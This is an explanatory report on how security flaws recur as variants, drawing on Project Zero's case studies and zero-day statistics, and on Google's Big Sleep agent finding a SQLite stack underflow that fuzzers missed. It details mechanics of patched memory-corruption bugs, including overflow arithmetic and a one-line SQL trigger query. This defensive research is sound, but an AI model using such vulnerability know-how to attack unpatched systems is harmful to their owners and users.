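# Google Big Sleep's variant analysis and Project Zero's research on recurring vulnerabilities

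## What a vulnerability variant is and how a fix leaves one behind

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets an attacker make a program do something its makers never intended, such as run the attacker's own code. A variant is a vulnerability closely related to an earlier one. It may share the earlier one's underlying mistake, repeat the same pattern, or exist because the earlier fix was incomplete or was later undone. Variant analysis means starting from a known vulnerability and looking for others like it.

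Much of the public writing on variants comes from Project Zero, a team of security researchers that Google set up in July 2014. Evans (2014) announced that the team aimed to reduce the number of people harmed by targeted attacks and would study any widely used software, not only Google's. The team later shortened its objective to "make 0-day hard". It is still active, and in January 2026 it described an attack on the Pixel 9 phone that needs no action from the owner (Google Project Zero, 2026).

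Big Sleep is an AI agent that Google Project Zero and Google DeepMind built to look for vulnerabilities. It consists of a language model equipped with tools such as a debugger and a code browser. Its first published find, a flaw in the database engine SQLite, came from a variant analysis experiment. Project Zero said a key motive for the project was that attackers kept exploiting variants of flaws that vendors had already patched.

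A zero-day, or 0-day, is a vulnerability that attackers can use before the vendor has a fix. It is exploited "in the wild" when someone uses it in a real attack. An n-day is a publicly known vulnerability, usually with a fix, that attackers can still use on systems whose owners have not updated. Each public vulnerability has an identifier called a CVE number, such as CVE-2020-0674. Variants matter because an attacker who studies a published vulnerability can find an unfixed variant of it, which is a zero-day that works even on fully updated machines.

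The root cause of a vulnerability is the underlying mistake in the code, as distinct from the path an exploit took to reach it. Programmers record changes to a code base as commits, and a commit's diff shows line by line what changed. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see which make it fail. Fratric (2018) ran a fuzzer for 100 million iterations against the code behind Apple's Safari browser, at an estimated computing cost of about $1,000, and found nine distinct bugs. Eight were use-after-free errors, in which a program keeps using memory after giving it back. Several of the cases below involve the same kind of error.

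### Complete patches, and three kinds of analysis

In *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, Project Zero's Maddie Stone calls a patch correct if it no longer allows any exploitation of the vulnerability, and comprehensive if it applies the fix everywhere it is needed, covering all the variants. A complete patch is both. According to Stone, vendors often release incomplete patches because they block only the path used by the proof of concept (the small program or file that demonstrates a flaw) and leave other paths to the same mistake open.

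A "comprehensive" patch covers all the variants, but nobody can tell whether a patch does that without having looked for them, so calling a patch comprehensive is only as reliable as the search for variants.

Stone (2022), in an overview of that year's attacks, distinguishes several kinds of analysis. Root cause analysis identifies the underlying vulnerability and, if possible, how it got into the code. Variant analysis looks for similar vulnerabilities, which may be the same pattern elsewhere, other errors in the same component, or bugs a fuzzer finds after someone works out why it missed the original. Patch analysis compares a proposed or released fix with the root cause. Exploit technique analysis examines how attackers use a flaw. Root cause analysis generally has to come first, because a researcher who mistakes the path an exploit takes to the vulnerability for the vulnerability itself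 will search for the wrong pattern and approve a patch that only blocks that path.

In practice, one document often holds all of this. The template that Stone (2020) published for exploited zero-days has fields for the bug class, a guess at how the attackers found the flaw, and areas for variant analysis. Variant analysis can be tedious. Google Project Zero's *CVE-2019-2215*, on an exploited Android flaw, describes a manual search for one pattern of error in 214 of the 236 Linux kernel files that called a particular function. The researchers skipped the other 22 because they looked like copies, and remark that an automated query would have been more efficient.

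### The same flaw by another path

JScript, the legacy JavaScript engine in Microsoft's Internet Explorer, has a garbage collector that frees the memory of variables a script can no longer reach. This is safe only if the collector tracks every place where a script might still hold a variable. In January 2018, Ivan Fratric of Project Zero used a fuzzer and found several places that the collector did not track. A script could store a variable in one of these places, delete all other references to it, let the collector run, and then use memory that the engine had already freed.

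Attackers then exploited one untracked place after another. Google's Threat Analysis Group found CVE-2018-8653 in use in December 2018. In that bug, the collector did not track "this", the object a function is working on, while the engine ran a callback (a function the web page supplies) during a test of an object's ancestry. In CVE-2019-1367, from September 2019, the collector did not track the arguments array, the list of values passed to a function, during a sort.

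Microsoft's patch for CVE-2019-1367 was neither correct nor comprehensive. Stone reports that the existing proof of concept still triggered the flaw on a patched system. Fratric had also found that the same array went untracked while the engine converted an object into JSON, a text format for data. Microsoft fixed both problems in November as CVE-2019-1429. CVE-2020-0674 followed in January 2020. It involved a sort again, and the only real difference was that the script now held the variable under the name of an individual argument instead of through the array.

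According to the Threat Analysis Group, one actor exploited all four zero-days. The actor used the same exploitation method each time, so each new zero-day needed little more than a new trigger. In her review of 2019, Stone (2020) counted four separate chances for the attackers after the bug class was public.

Defenders had also searched for related flaws. Stone, Fratric and Lecigne (2020), in *CVE-2019-1367*, describe trying by hand to free function arguments in every JScript callback they knew, and running a fuzzer against an engine modified to crash immediately on any use of a freed variable. They list one find, the JSON flaw. The named-argument flaw, which Stone (2020), in *CVE-2020-0674*, calls a "trivial variant", turned up in an attack about three months after the JSON one. A fifth flaw in the family, involving a temporary string used in joining two strings, was patched in April 2020.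 People who knew the exact pattern and were looking for it still did not list every instance. This is a good argument for the remedy Stone and her colleagues proposed, which was to fix the whole class, probably by rewriting the garbage collector.

### A check in the wrong place

Chrome uses FreeType, an open-source library for drawing fonts. Some fonts contain small PNG images, and one FreeType function loads them. The function works out how much memory the image needs at four bytes per pixel, reserves a buffer of that size, and has the image written into it.

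In 2014 Mateusz Jurczyk of Project Zero reported CVE-2014-9665, an overflow in that calculation. An image 32,768 pixels wide and high, for example, needs 32,768 × 32,768 × 4 = 4,294,967,296 bytes, or 2³². A 32-bit number cannot represent that value, so the result wraps round to zero and the buffer is far too small. FreeType's developers added a check that rejected any image with a side above 32,767 pixels.

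The limit was sensible, but the function checked it too late. A PNG file records its width and height as 32-bit numbers, and FreeType copied them into 16-bit fields before comparing them with the limit. A 16-bit field can only hold numbers up to 65,535, so it keeps only the remainder of a larger number after division by 65,536.

Take an image 65,540 pixels wide and 100 high:

- The width in the 16-bit field becomes 65,540 − 65,536 = 4, which passes the check.
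- FreeType reserves 4 × 100 × 4 = 1,600 bytes.
- The code that writes the image still uses the original width, so a single row takes 65,540 × 4 = 262,160 bytes.

The first row alone runs 260,560 bytes past the end of the buffer. This overflow is CVE-2020-15999, which attackers were using against Chrome in October 2020. According to Arch Linux's *CVE-2020-15999 log*, the buffer cannot hold the bitmap if the original width or height exceeds 65,535.

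The 2020 fix moved the check earlier, so that it applied to the numbers in the PNG header before any copying. Stone points out that putting the check there in 2014 would have prevented both overflows. The two errors differ in detail, since one is a multiplication that overflows and the other is a number that loses its upper half. They count as variants because both come from trusting the dimensions in the file, and the first patch fixed only the multiplication.

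### A fix that someone later undid

A vulnerability can return even after a complete patch. CVE-2022-22620, which Stone (2022) calls a "zombie", was a use-after-free in WebKit, Safari's browser engine. It involved the object that stores a page's state in the browser history. WebKit protects such objects by reference counting. Each part of the program that needs the object adds one to a counter, and WebKit frees the memory when the counter falls to zero. The function that moves the user to another spot on the same page used the object without adding to the counter. While the function ran, a script on the page could replace the history entry, which removed the last counted reference. WebKit then freed the object's memory, and the function kept using it.

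Sergei Glazunov had reported this mistake in 2013, through a different code path. The developers responded about as well as anyone could ask. They fixed it on every path, including the one that attackers would use years later, added a test, and explained the fix in the commit message.

Two large clean-up commits in October and December 2016 removed the protection. The October commit changed 40 files. The December commit changed 95, adding more than 1,300 lines and deleting about as many. The reason listed in the December change log for dropping the counted reference was "No one was passing ownership." Stone suspects that the October changes had made this look true. The 2013 test didn't catch the flaw because it exercised the original path, which other hardening still protected. The flaw remained in the code for five years, until Apple fixed it in early 2022, after attackers had exploited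 it as a zero-day.

Stone writes in the root cause analysis that the attackers may have noticed the reversal by watching commits. Stone suggests that defenders also search commits for any that replace a reference-counted pointer with a raw one.

### The same mistake in a separate descendant

Before 2000, Apple and Microsoft both took copies of Adobe's font software, Adobe Type Manager, and each then maintained its own copy. The fonts the software handles contain small programs that draw the letters. An interpreter runs these programs and stores their working numbers on an operand stack, a short array with a pointer to the current top.

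Jurczyk (2015) described CVE-2015-0093, a flaw in an instruction called "blend" that affected both the Windows kernel and Adobe Reader. The font supplies a count, *n*, and the interpreter moves the pointer down by *n* × (*k* − 1) entries, where *k* is the number of master designs in the font. The developers had written four safety checks and missed one case, a negative *n*. With *k* = 2 and *n* = −100 the pointer moves up by 100 entries, on a stack that has 48. From there the font's program can read and rewrite the interpreter's own memory. (Stone's text once gives the number as CVE-2015-0993, but INCIBE's *CVE-2015-0993* (2015), an entry in a Spanish vulnerability database, describes an unrelated logout flaw in industrial software.)

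Apple's copy lacked the same check in another instruction, "callothersubr". Jurczyk and Glazunov (2021) explain in *CVE-2020-27930* that the interpreter subtracts *n* from the pointer and then checks only that the pointer is not below the bottom of the stack. A negative *n* can therefore move the pointer past the top. Attackers used this flaw against iPhones in 2020, six years after Jurczyk had reported the "blend" flaw to Microsoft.

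It is hard to call this an incomplete patch, because Microsoft could not fix Apple's code, and Stone doubts that current disclosure norms would have led anyone to expect Apple to pick up the fix. But the risk was foreseeable, since Jurczyk had warned in 2015 that comparing the copies could expose checks that one vendor had added and another lacked. Jurczyk (2021) analysed another flaw in the Windows copy that had been fixed in Adobe's for several years.

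### How far apart two flaws can be

Stone's 2020 table lists two earlier relatives of CVE-2020-6572, a use-after-free in the part of Chrome for Android that plays copy-protected audio. Starting the decoder twice, with two different decryption modules, left the decoder with a pointer to the first module after that module had been freed. In *CVE-2020-6572*, Hawkes calls one relative, CVE-2019-13695, "essentially the same bug", reached through an error path. In the other, CVE-2019-5870, the program registered a decryption module twice but removed only one of the two records when the module was destroyed. Hawkes describes it only as a similar bug in the same component. Stone concedes that one could argue CVE-2019-5870 is not a variant, but defends including it as an early sign of problems with object lifetimes in that code.

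The term "variant" loses most of its usefulness if a shared component and a shared kind of error are enough to qualify. Memory corruption accounted for 63% of the exploited zero-days of 2019 in Stone's review, and half of those flaws were use-after-free errors. Nearly a third of the year's cases would then be variants of one another based on bug class alone. The JScript analyses use "bug class" much more narrowly, to mean a JScript variable that the garbage collector does not track. At that level of detail, a researcher who knows the class knows what to look for and where.

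Stone's writing contains two possible tests for a variant, which can give different results. The first is whether a complete patch for the earlier flaw would have removed the later one. The JScript and FreeType flaws pass, but the Apple font flaw fails because the code belonged to another company. The second is whether understanding the earlier flaw makes the later one much easier to exploit. The font flaw easily passes this test. Jurczyk and Glazunov thought it most likely that the attackers had found it by auditing the code directly, but "variant" describes how two flaws are related, however they were found. CVE-2019-5870 probably fails the first test, and on the second it offers little more than a hint about where to look.

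Project Zero does not use the label "variant" consistently. Hawkes says that work on the Chrome flaw led to a vulnerability in a Qualcomm graphics chip, but that it is not a variant. Jurczyk and Glazunov list four other Apple font flaws as variants of CVE-2020-27930, including a leak of uninitialized memory, which does not involve a negative count. Three of the four closely match other flaws that Jurczyk had reported in the Microsoft and Adobe copies by 2015, so they look more like variants of those.

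Variant analysis can also find bugs that are not strictly variants. Google Project Zero describes the SQLite bug that Big Sleep found as "only loosely related" to the code change the agent started from, and adds that this is not uncommon in manual variant analysis. The distinction matters little to someone hunting for bugs. It matters more for statistics such as the one from Google (2023) that 17 of the 41 zero-days found in the wild in 2022 were variants, because each borderline case has to be counted as either a variant or a new bug.

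## How many exploited zero-days were variants, 2020 to 2022

Project Zero's figures on variants come from *0day "In the Wild"*, its public spreadsheet of zero-days that attackers were caught using. The team released it in May 2019, with entries going back to July 2014. Project Zero compiled it from public sources and warned against drawing broad conclusions about attackers from such limited data. According to the spreadsheet's notes, the team generally included only products that it had researched or planned to research soon. It left out software that the maker no longer supported and flaws that attackers began exploiting after publication but before a patch was available.

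By July 2020, Stone and her colleagues had worked out the root causes of 8 of the 20 zero-days counted for 2019. They often had little evidence to work from. Stone's *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021* reports public exploit samples for only 5 of that year's 58 zero-days. It is hard to tell whether a flaw is a variant without knowing its root cause, so the counts probably miss some variants.

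The totals cover only zero-days that were "detected and disclosed", and nobody knows how many others attackers used. As Stone pointed out in the review of 2019, if every defender stopped looking, there would appear to be no zero-day attacks.

| Period | Zero-days counted | Finding | Variant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24 | 6 variants | 25% |
| 2021 | 58 | no variant count; 2 judged novel | none published |
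| 2022, to June 15 | 18 | at least 9 variants | at least 50% |
| 2022, whole year | 41 | 17 variants | 41% |

The last two rows overlap, so the table has only two separate yearly shares, 25% and 41%, which is very little to base a trend on. Even if the underlying share had been the same in both years, a gap at least this wide would occur about 28% of the time, according to a standard test for small samples.

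### The missing count for 2021

Stone judged novelty by whether the bug patterns, targeted components and exploitation techniques were already familiar from public research. That is a much looser question than whether each bug was a variant of an earlier one, so "2 of 58 novel" does not mean that the other 56 (97%) were variants. A use-after-free in a well-studied part of a browser is not novel by Stone's standard, even if no earlier bug closely resembles it.

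Both novel cases were part of FORCEDENTRY, an attack on iPhones through iMessage. One used a classic integer overflow, but it impressed Stone because the attackers had built a small working computer out of the logical operations in an image format. The other used only logic errors to escape the sandbox, which confines a program to its own part of the device. Stone was therefore judging the exploit as well as the flaw, so an attack could count as novel even if its flaw was a variant.

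Stone describes at least four of the 2021 flaws as similar to a particular earlier one. In one, Chrome's audio code failed to lock a buffer that two threads were using, much like a flaw that attackers had exploited in 2019. Another, in macOS, was a "pretty close variant" of a flaw from 2020. Stone gave these as examples and didn't attempt a full count, so the true figure for 2021 could be almost anywhere between 4 and 56.

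### Checking the counts for 2020 and 2022

One of the six variants from 2020, CVE-2020-6820, may not belong in the data. It was a use-after-free in Firefox's cache management code. Mozilla's advisory marked it as exploited, so Stone kept it on the list, but she doubted that anyone had used it. Neither she nor Mozilla's engineers knew of a way to trigger the flaw without shutting down the process, which would make an attack impractical. Without CVE-2020-6820, the 2020 share is 5 of 23, or 22%.

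Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) counts 17 of the 41 zero-days exploited in 2022 as variants, which is 41.5% and matches its main figure for that year. It also says that "more than 20%" were variants of earlier exploited zero-days, but the eight it lists, seven variants of zero-days from 2021 and one from 2020, make up only 19.5%. A later sentence gives the 40% share as a figure for 2020, which must be a mistake for 2022.

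Two rows in Google's table of variants also seem to contain clerical errors, though neither affects the total. The row for Firefox's WebGPU code has the CVE number of a different Firefox flaw, which Mozilla patched on the same day. One of the two rows for Microsoft's Exchange mail server gives the predecessor a 2023 CVE number, which would make it later than the variant, although the label beside it, "ProxyShell", refers to flaws from 2021.

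Most of the year's 17 variants, 11 of them, came to light by mid-June. Two of the other six were Exchange flaws, which Recorded Future (2022) dates to the end of September. Microsoft patched two more in November, one in the Windows print spooler, which CXOToday describes, and one in a Windows scripting engine, which *Microsoft Patch Tuesday, November 2022* (2022) lists. The last two, in Chrome and WebKit, were not among the 18 zero-days that Project Zero had recorded by June 15, so they almost certainly belong to the second half of the year as well.

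Variants made up 11 of the 20 zero-days Google counted in the first half of the year (55%) and 6 of the 21 it counted in the second (29%). Chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 12% of the time, so the drop is only weak evidence of a real decline, but it does count against the idea that variants were steadily taking over. Extrapolating from the first-half rate would have predicted about 12 variants in the second half, roughly twice the actual number.

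The count for the first half also grew later, as researchers recognised more of the known zero-days as variants. Stone identified at least nine variants among the 18 zero-days known by mid-June. Google's table a year later added two more from the same 18, one in Firefox and one in the Sophos firewall.

### Whether the variants were preventable

In her 2020 review, Stone wrote that a quarter of the year's zero-days "could potentially have been avoided" with more thorough investigation and patching. In mid-2022 she made a stronger claim, that at least half of the zero-days so far that year "could have been prevented" with more comprehensive patching and regression tests, which check that an old bug has not come back. Both fractions are the share of zero-days that were variants, so she treated every variant as preventable.

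That holds only where a complete patch for the earlier flaw would have removed the later one. Among the 2020 cases, a complete earlier patch would have removed the JScript and FreeType flaws but not the Apple font flaw. It would also have removed CVE-2020-0986, a flaw in a Windows process that lets 32-bit programs print. An attacker who had taken over Internet Explorer could send this process a message that controlled the source, destination and size of a memory copy. CVE-2019-0880, which attackers had already exploited, differed only in the message type, which was 0x75 instead of 0x6D.

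The other two are less clear. The Chrome audio flaw probably qualifies, since a researcher had reported the most closely related bug seven months earlier. If anyone exploited the Firefox flaw, it probably qualifies too, because Mozilla had patched a use-after-free on the same execution path about four months before.

On this reading, three of the 24 zero-days (13%) were clearly preventable, and perhaps two more were, for a total of five (21%). Even the higher figure is less than a quarter, though that is still a lot for attacks that people tend to think can't be stopped.

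The claim for the first half of 2022 is harder to assess. Stone's explanations of five of the nine variants support it. For a Windows flaw and a Chrome flaw, the vendors had blocked the demonstration exploit's path without fixing the root cause. For a WebKit flaw and the Windows flaw known as PetitPotam, earlier fixes had stopped working. In an iOS driver, Apple had set a maximum size but no minimum. These five are 28% of the 18 zero-days.

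The other four may also have been preventable, but being listed as variants does not establish that. For example, Stone lists Follina as a variant of CVE-2021-40444. The earlier flaw was an error in how Internet Explorer's browser engine parsed web addresses, and attackers exploited it through Office documents. Follina was in a Windows support tool, so a complete fix to the parser would not obviously have prevented it.

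The best evidence for Stone's view may be cases that the variant count left out. In 2020, researchers found that vendors had not properly fixed three exploited vulnerabilities. For one of these, the printing flaw, Microsoft's first patch replaced the raw memory addresses in the message with offsets, which changed how an attacker would trigger the flaw but did not remove it. Stone's team reported this in September 2020 with a working demonstration, and in January 2021 Microsoft added checks that kept every copy inside the message's buffer.

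Another was a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The attackers needed to change only a couple of lines to get around the first patch, but Sergei Glazunov of Project Zero noticed and reported the gap. None of the leftover flaws appears among Stone's six exploited variants, so checking patches sometimes finds holes before attackers use them. Microsoft first listed the JScript leftover as exploited but withdrew that a day later.

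Preventing a zero-day also does not necessarily prevent an attack. Attackers who lose one flaw can look for another or use cheaper methods, such as phishing and n-days, which Google says often work just as well. Stone's more modest aim is to make attackers "start from scratch" each time defenders catch an exploit. The evidence supports that aim much better than it supports an estimate of how many attacks would have been prevented.

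### What defenders are able to see

Google gives four possible reasons for the rise from 25% to over 40%. Defenders may have become better at recognising variants, or better at detecting attacks that use them. Attackers may be exploiting more variants, or vendors may be fixing flaws less thoroughly. Google thinks the cause is probably a combination of these. Either of the first two would raise the share even if attackers and vendors behaved as before, and the two variants added to the first-half count show that defenders did become better at recognising variants.

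In the review of 2021, Stone asked a more basic question, whether the same bug patterns keep turning up because attackers prefer them or because defenders know how to detect them. A security team that has studied one exploit can search for others like it, but it has no comparable starting point for finding something entirely new. Stone answered tentatively that public research suggested attackers could succeed with familiar kinds of flaws most of the time, but she would still have expected a few more surprises.

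If defenders were twice as likely to catch a variant as any other zero-day, the 17 variants and 24 other flaws detected in 2022 would mean that there were really 48 others for every 17 variants. The real share of variants would then be 26%. Nobody has measured how the two detection rates actually compare.

Other parts of the data also show clear signs of uneven detection. Microsoft products accounted for 11 of the 20 zero-days of 2019, and Stone thought the more likely explanation was that defenders had spent longer building detection tools for Windows. From mid-2014 to the end of 2021, the spreadsheet contained only two zero-days in messaging apps, although Project Zero knew that attackers wanted them. Disclosure also affects the count. Anonymous reporters submitted 12 of the 58 zero-days of 2021, which would probably never have become public if Apple and Android had not recently started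 marking exploited flaws in their security bulletins.

There is also no baseline for how many vulnerabilities are variants in general, including those that nobody exploits, so the reviews can't show that attackers favour variants. Stone remarks that most researchers find more than one vulnerability at a time, which suggests that the general figure might be high too. The reviews do show that attackers repeatedly developed working zero-days from flaws closely related to known ones.

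### Where the series stops

In July 2023, Google announced that the tracking programme had moved from Project Zero to its Threat Analysis Group, which follows government-backed attackers and spyware companies. The published series of variant shares appears to end with 2022. *We're All in this Together* (Stone, Semrau and Sadowski, 2024) reports 97 exploited zero-days for 2023, and *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 90 for 2025, but neither gives a variant share. For 2024, *Google's 2024 Zero-Day Report* (SOCRadar, 2025), a security company's summary of Google's review, lists the most common types of flaw but also gives no variant share.

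Google has also kept revising the totals. The 2020 figure rose from 24 to 25 within a year. The 2021 figure rose from 58 to 69, and then to 106 when Stone and her co-authors merged the Threat Analysis Group's records with those of Mandiant, a security company Google had acquired. The same merger raised the 2022 figure from 41 to 62. Nobody has published how many of the 21 additional flaws were variants. If the original 41 are all still on the list, variants could make up anywhere from 27% (17 of 62) to 61% (38 of 62) of the 2022 total.

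The zero-days have also changed. Memory corruption accounted for 67% of them in 2021, and Charrier and colleagues put memory safety errors at roughly 35% for 2025. Almost half of the 2025 flaws were in business products such as firewalls and VPN appliances, many of them outside the range of software Project Zero used to study. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) adds that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery and exploitation, and the types of vulnerabilities people find. Google's later reviews offer no way to tell whether the 41% still holds for attacks in 2026.

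## The SQLite experiment and the comparison with fuzzing

Big Sleep grew out of Naptime, a framework for doing vulnerability research with language models. Glazunov and Brand (2024) described Naptime in June 2024, about a year after Project Zero began work on it. Automating variant analysis was a particular aim from the start. They chose the name because they hoped to take regular naps while the tool helped with their jobs.

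Naptime gives a language model tools that match the way a human researcher works:

- A code browser shows the source of any function or variable and lists the places that refer to it.
- A Python interpreter does calculations and builds precise inputs for the target program.
- A debugger runs the target on a chosen input, pauses it at chosen lines and reads out values.
- A reporter lets the agent claim success, or give up when it is stuck.

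A claim of success counts only if a separate controller confirms it, usually by checking that the target crashes, so the researchers don't have to sift through plausible but wrong explanations. They also compile the target with AddressSanitizer, which stops a program when it reads or writes memory out of bounds, because many such errors would otherwise have no visible effect.

Glazunov and Brand had hoped a model could weigh several hypotheses in one trajectory (a complete run of the agent). This turned out to be very inefficient, so they instead start many independent trajectories and use the automatic check to pick the ones that worked.

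Project Zero tested Naptime on CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark from Meta. The benchmark originally showed the model the source of a small program and required it to answer immediately, without reasoning first, with an input that would exploit the program. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1 on the buffer overflow tests in that format, and 1.00 with Naptime and ten trajectories per test. Repeated attempts explain only a small part of the gain. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.20 with twenty attempts at the original prompt, and 0.71 with a single Naptime trajectory.

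These models are long out of date, and the tests were easier than real research because every test program had a bug and the model always reached it through the same kind of input. Glazunov and Brand pointed out that much of security research is finding the right places to look.

### A recent commit as the starting point

In autumn 2024, Google Project Zero tried its agent on SQLite. Team Atlanta, a competitor in an AI security contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, had recently found a null-pointer dereference there, which usually just crashes the program. Project Zero wanted to see whether its own agent could find something more serious.

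The researchers collected recent commits to SQLite and removed trivial and documentation-only changes by hand. They gave the agent the commit message and the diff, and asked it to search the current code for related issues that might still need fixing. The successful run used Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The inputs were ordinary recent commits, not a set of security patches. In SecurityWeek's *Google Says Its AI Found SQLite Vulnerability That Fuzzing Missed*, however, Eduard Kovacs wrote that the agent started from a recently patched vulnerability, which would have been much closer to the attacks Stone counted.

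The seed commit, 1976c3f7, concerned virtual tables. A virtual table looks like an ordinary table in a query, but code produces its rows on demand. When SQLite plans a query, it passes the conditions in the WHERE clause to that code, which determines the ones it can use. According to the agent's summary, the commit changed how the planner looks up conditions shared by the branches of an OR. The old lookup probably used the wrong index numbers, which could lead to slow queries or wrong results.

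Debian's *bestindexC.test* (2024), a copy of the test file that the agent later adapted, tests this behaviour with a virtual table that rejects any query without values for columns a, b and c. SQLite must accept a query if both branches of the OR supply b and c, and reject it if the second branch leaves out b. These tests check that SQLite plans queries properly and returns the right rows, and have no obvious connection with memory safety.

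### Where the flaw came from

The flaw was in a different piece of code, the virtual table `generate_series`, which produces a sequence of integers. For example, `generate_series(1,10,1)` returns the numbers from 1 to 10. The table's columns are `value` (number 0), `start` (1), `stop` (2) and `step` (3). SQLite represents each row's number, the rowid, as column −1.

Debian's *series.c* comes from SQLite version 3.46.1, released on 13 August 2024 (SQLite, 2024). One line in the file skips every condition on a column numbered below 1, including `value` and the rowid.

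According to a note dated 22 August 2024 in the later development version of the file (SQLite, 2015, since revised), `generate_series` can now use conditions on `value`. To allow this, the developers replaced the old line with one that treats column 0 separately. They did not add a line for column −1, so conditions on the rowid then reached code that could not handle them.

Glazunov's (2024) bug report, *SQLite3 generate_series Stack Buffer Underflow*, has a 90-day disclosure deadline of 7 January 2025, so it was filed around 9 October 2024. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the day they heard of it. The first version to include the new `value` feature was 3.47.0, released on 21 October (SQLite, 2024). The flaw was therefore in the development code for about seven weeks and never reached an official release.

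### A write below the array

The faulty function, `seriesBestIndex`, loops through the conditions in a query. It records the position of each useful condition in `aIdx`, an array with seven entries numbered 0 to 6. For conditions on `start`, `stop` and `step`, it subtracts 1 from the column number, `iColumn`, to get the entry number, `iCol`. If the condition is an equality, it then stores the condition's position in `aIdx[iCol]`.

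| Condition on | `iColumn` | `iCol` | Effect in the flawed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| `value` | 0 | not computed | separate code deals with it |
| `start` | 1 | 0 | writes to `aIdx[0]` |
| `stop` | 2 | 1 | writes to `aIdx[1]` |
| `step` | 3 | 2 | writes to `aIdx[2]` |
| rowid | −1 | −2 | writes to `aIdx[-2]`, below the array |

C does not check that an array index is valid. Each entry takes four bytes, so `aIdx[-2]` refers to the memory eight bytes before the start of the array. The AddressSanitizer output in Glazunov's report shows the array starting at byte 32 of the function's stack memory and the write landing eight bytes earlier, at byte 24.

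Just before the write, the code asserts that `iCol` lies between 0 and 2. An assertion is a check that developers add to catch their own mistakes. In a debug build, a failed assertion aborts the program before it does any damage.

A release build leaves the assertion out, so the write goes ahead. In the team's tests, it overwrote the lower 32 bits of `pConstraint`, the pointer to the condition that the loop is examining. The next pass of the loop follows the damaged pointer. An attacker cannot freely choose the value written, because it is the condition's position in the list. Google Project Zero still judged the flaw likely to be exploitable, although the compiler and its settings determine what is stored below the array in memory.

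The SQLite flaw was exploitable, but its practical risk was limited. Glazunov noted that SQLite enables `generate_series` by default only in its command-line shell, not in the library that other programs embed.

### How the agent got there

The agent began by summarizing the seed commit and guessed that the most likely vulnerability was incorrect handling of WHERE conditions in two functions of the query planner. After several more steps, it ran a modified version of the commit's test case. The test failed because it needed a virtual table module for the scripting language Tcl, and the team's build did not include that module.

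The agent worked out from the error message that the module was missing and that it still needed a virtual table. It searched the source for built-in ones, found several, and started with `generate_series`. In other runs the model used `generate_series` straight away, apparently because its existing knowledge of SQLite was strong.

At this stage the agent was still, in the team's words, "quite vague" about the error it was trying to provoke. It suspected a planner function called `whereLoopAddVirtualOne`. When a query uses `generate_series`, that function leads to `seriesBestIndex`, where the assertion failed. The agent had found a different bug from the one it was looking for, in nearby code.

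Its explanation became much more precise after the crash. The agent traced the failure to `iColumn`, noted that conditions on the rowid use −1, and wrote a query to trigger exactly that case:

`SELECT * FROM generate_series(1,10,1) WHERE ROWID = 1;`

The program crashed again, and the agent correctly explained in its report that `iCol` came out as −2. Its reasoning contained two small mistakes, neither of which affected the rowid case. The agent listed `step` and `stop` in the wrong order, and it treated any column number below 1 as a trigger for the failure, although the code handles column 0 separately.

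The published highlights leave out the most interesting step, how the agent came to write the first query that crashed SQLite. It may have had a reason to try the rowid, which would be evidence of insight into the code, or it may have tried several conditions until one caused a crash, which would be closer to well-informed fuzzing.

The agent's final summary also covers only the assertion failure. The account of what the write does in a release build comes from the researchers' commentary and Glazunov's report. An assertion failure is not necessarily a security problem, and Naptime's automatic check does not distinguish between the two, so someone still has to work out whether a confirmed crash matters. Glazunov and Brand had already run into this with another set of CyberSecEval 2 tests, where models could crash some programs through an assertion unrelated to the intended memory error. When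 they removed the assertion, GPT-4 Turbo's best score fell from 0.76 to 0.55.

### Whether the find was a variant

The SQLite vulnerability probably wasn't a variant, strictly speaking. A variant needs an earlier vulnerability, and the seed commit seems to have fixed an ordinary bug in query planning. Even if that bug counts as the earlier flaw, the link is weak. A more thorough version of the fix would not have touched `seriesBestIndex`. The planner was right to pass −1, since SQLite's code documents it as the number for the rowid. Understanding the planner bug also wouldn't reveal that `generate_series` mishandled that number.

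The two share a path through the code, because the planner functions in the seed commit handle the same lists of conditions that `seriesBestIndex` receives. That is enough to lead a researcher to the right area, and the team claimed only a loose connection. The flaw somewhat resembles the WebKit "zombie". In both cases, a later edit removed a protection, but nothing suggests that SQLite's developers wrote the original line to fix a vulnerability.

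The August 2024 change was a much more direct starting point. It removed the line that had kept rowid conditions out, and anyone reading that diff could have asked what else the line had kept out. The change was recent enough that the team may well have had it in the collection, but Google Project Zero does not say whether the agent received it or, if so, whether the agent found the flaw from it. If the agent missed the flaw when given that diff and found it from a loosely related one, luck probably played a large part.

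The experiment is therefore better described as a review of code around recent changes than as a search for variants in Stone's sense. It showed that an agent could start from a commit and find a previously unknown flaw nearby, but it did not test whether an agent can take a patched vulnerability and find the same mistake elsewhere, as attackers did with JScript.

### Why fuzzing had missed it

A single short query triggers the flaw, and SQLite is one of the more heavily fuzzed programs, so the team looked into why no fuzzer had found it. Fuzzers missed the flaw mostly because of their harnesses, the wrapper programs that feed inputs to the code. OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software, used a harness built without `generate_series`. Another harness, `fuzzingshell.c`, contained an older version of `seriesBestIndex` that did not have the flaw. There was a configuration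 for fuzzing the full command-line shell, but few people seem to have used it.

The usual fuzzers missed the flaw because they had never run the flawed code. SQLite's own tests came close, since the test file that the agent adapted has queries on `generate_series` with conditions on `value`, but none on the rowid.

The team then made a serious attempt to find the flaw with AFL, a widely used fuzzer that makes small changes to sample inputs and keeps the altered inputs that reach new parts of the program. The researchers followed SQLite's instructions, targeted the command-line shell, and checked that the sample inputs included the words `generate_series` and `rowid`. After 150 CPU-hours, AFL had not found the flaw. They also tried making the task easier, for instance by adding the necessary keywords to AFL's dictionary, but AFL would apparently find the flaw quickly only if it started with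 an input very close to the one that causes the crash.

Google Project Zero remarks that code coverage was a poor guide here, and the source code shows why. SQLite turns `generate_series(1,10)` into the conditions `start=1` and `stop=10`, which both harmlessly run the line that contains the faulty write. A condition on the rowid runs the same line with a different number. AFL therefore records no new coverage in this function, which leaves it no basis there for keeping an input that is getting closer to the crash.

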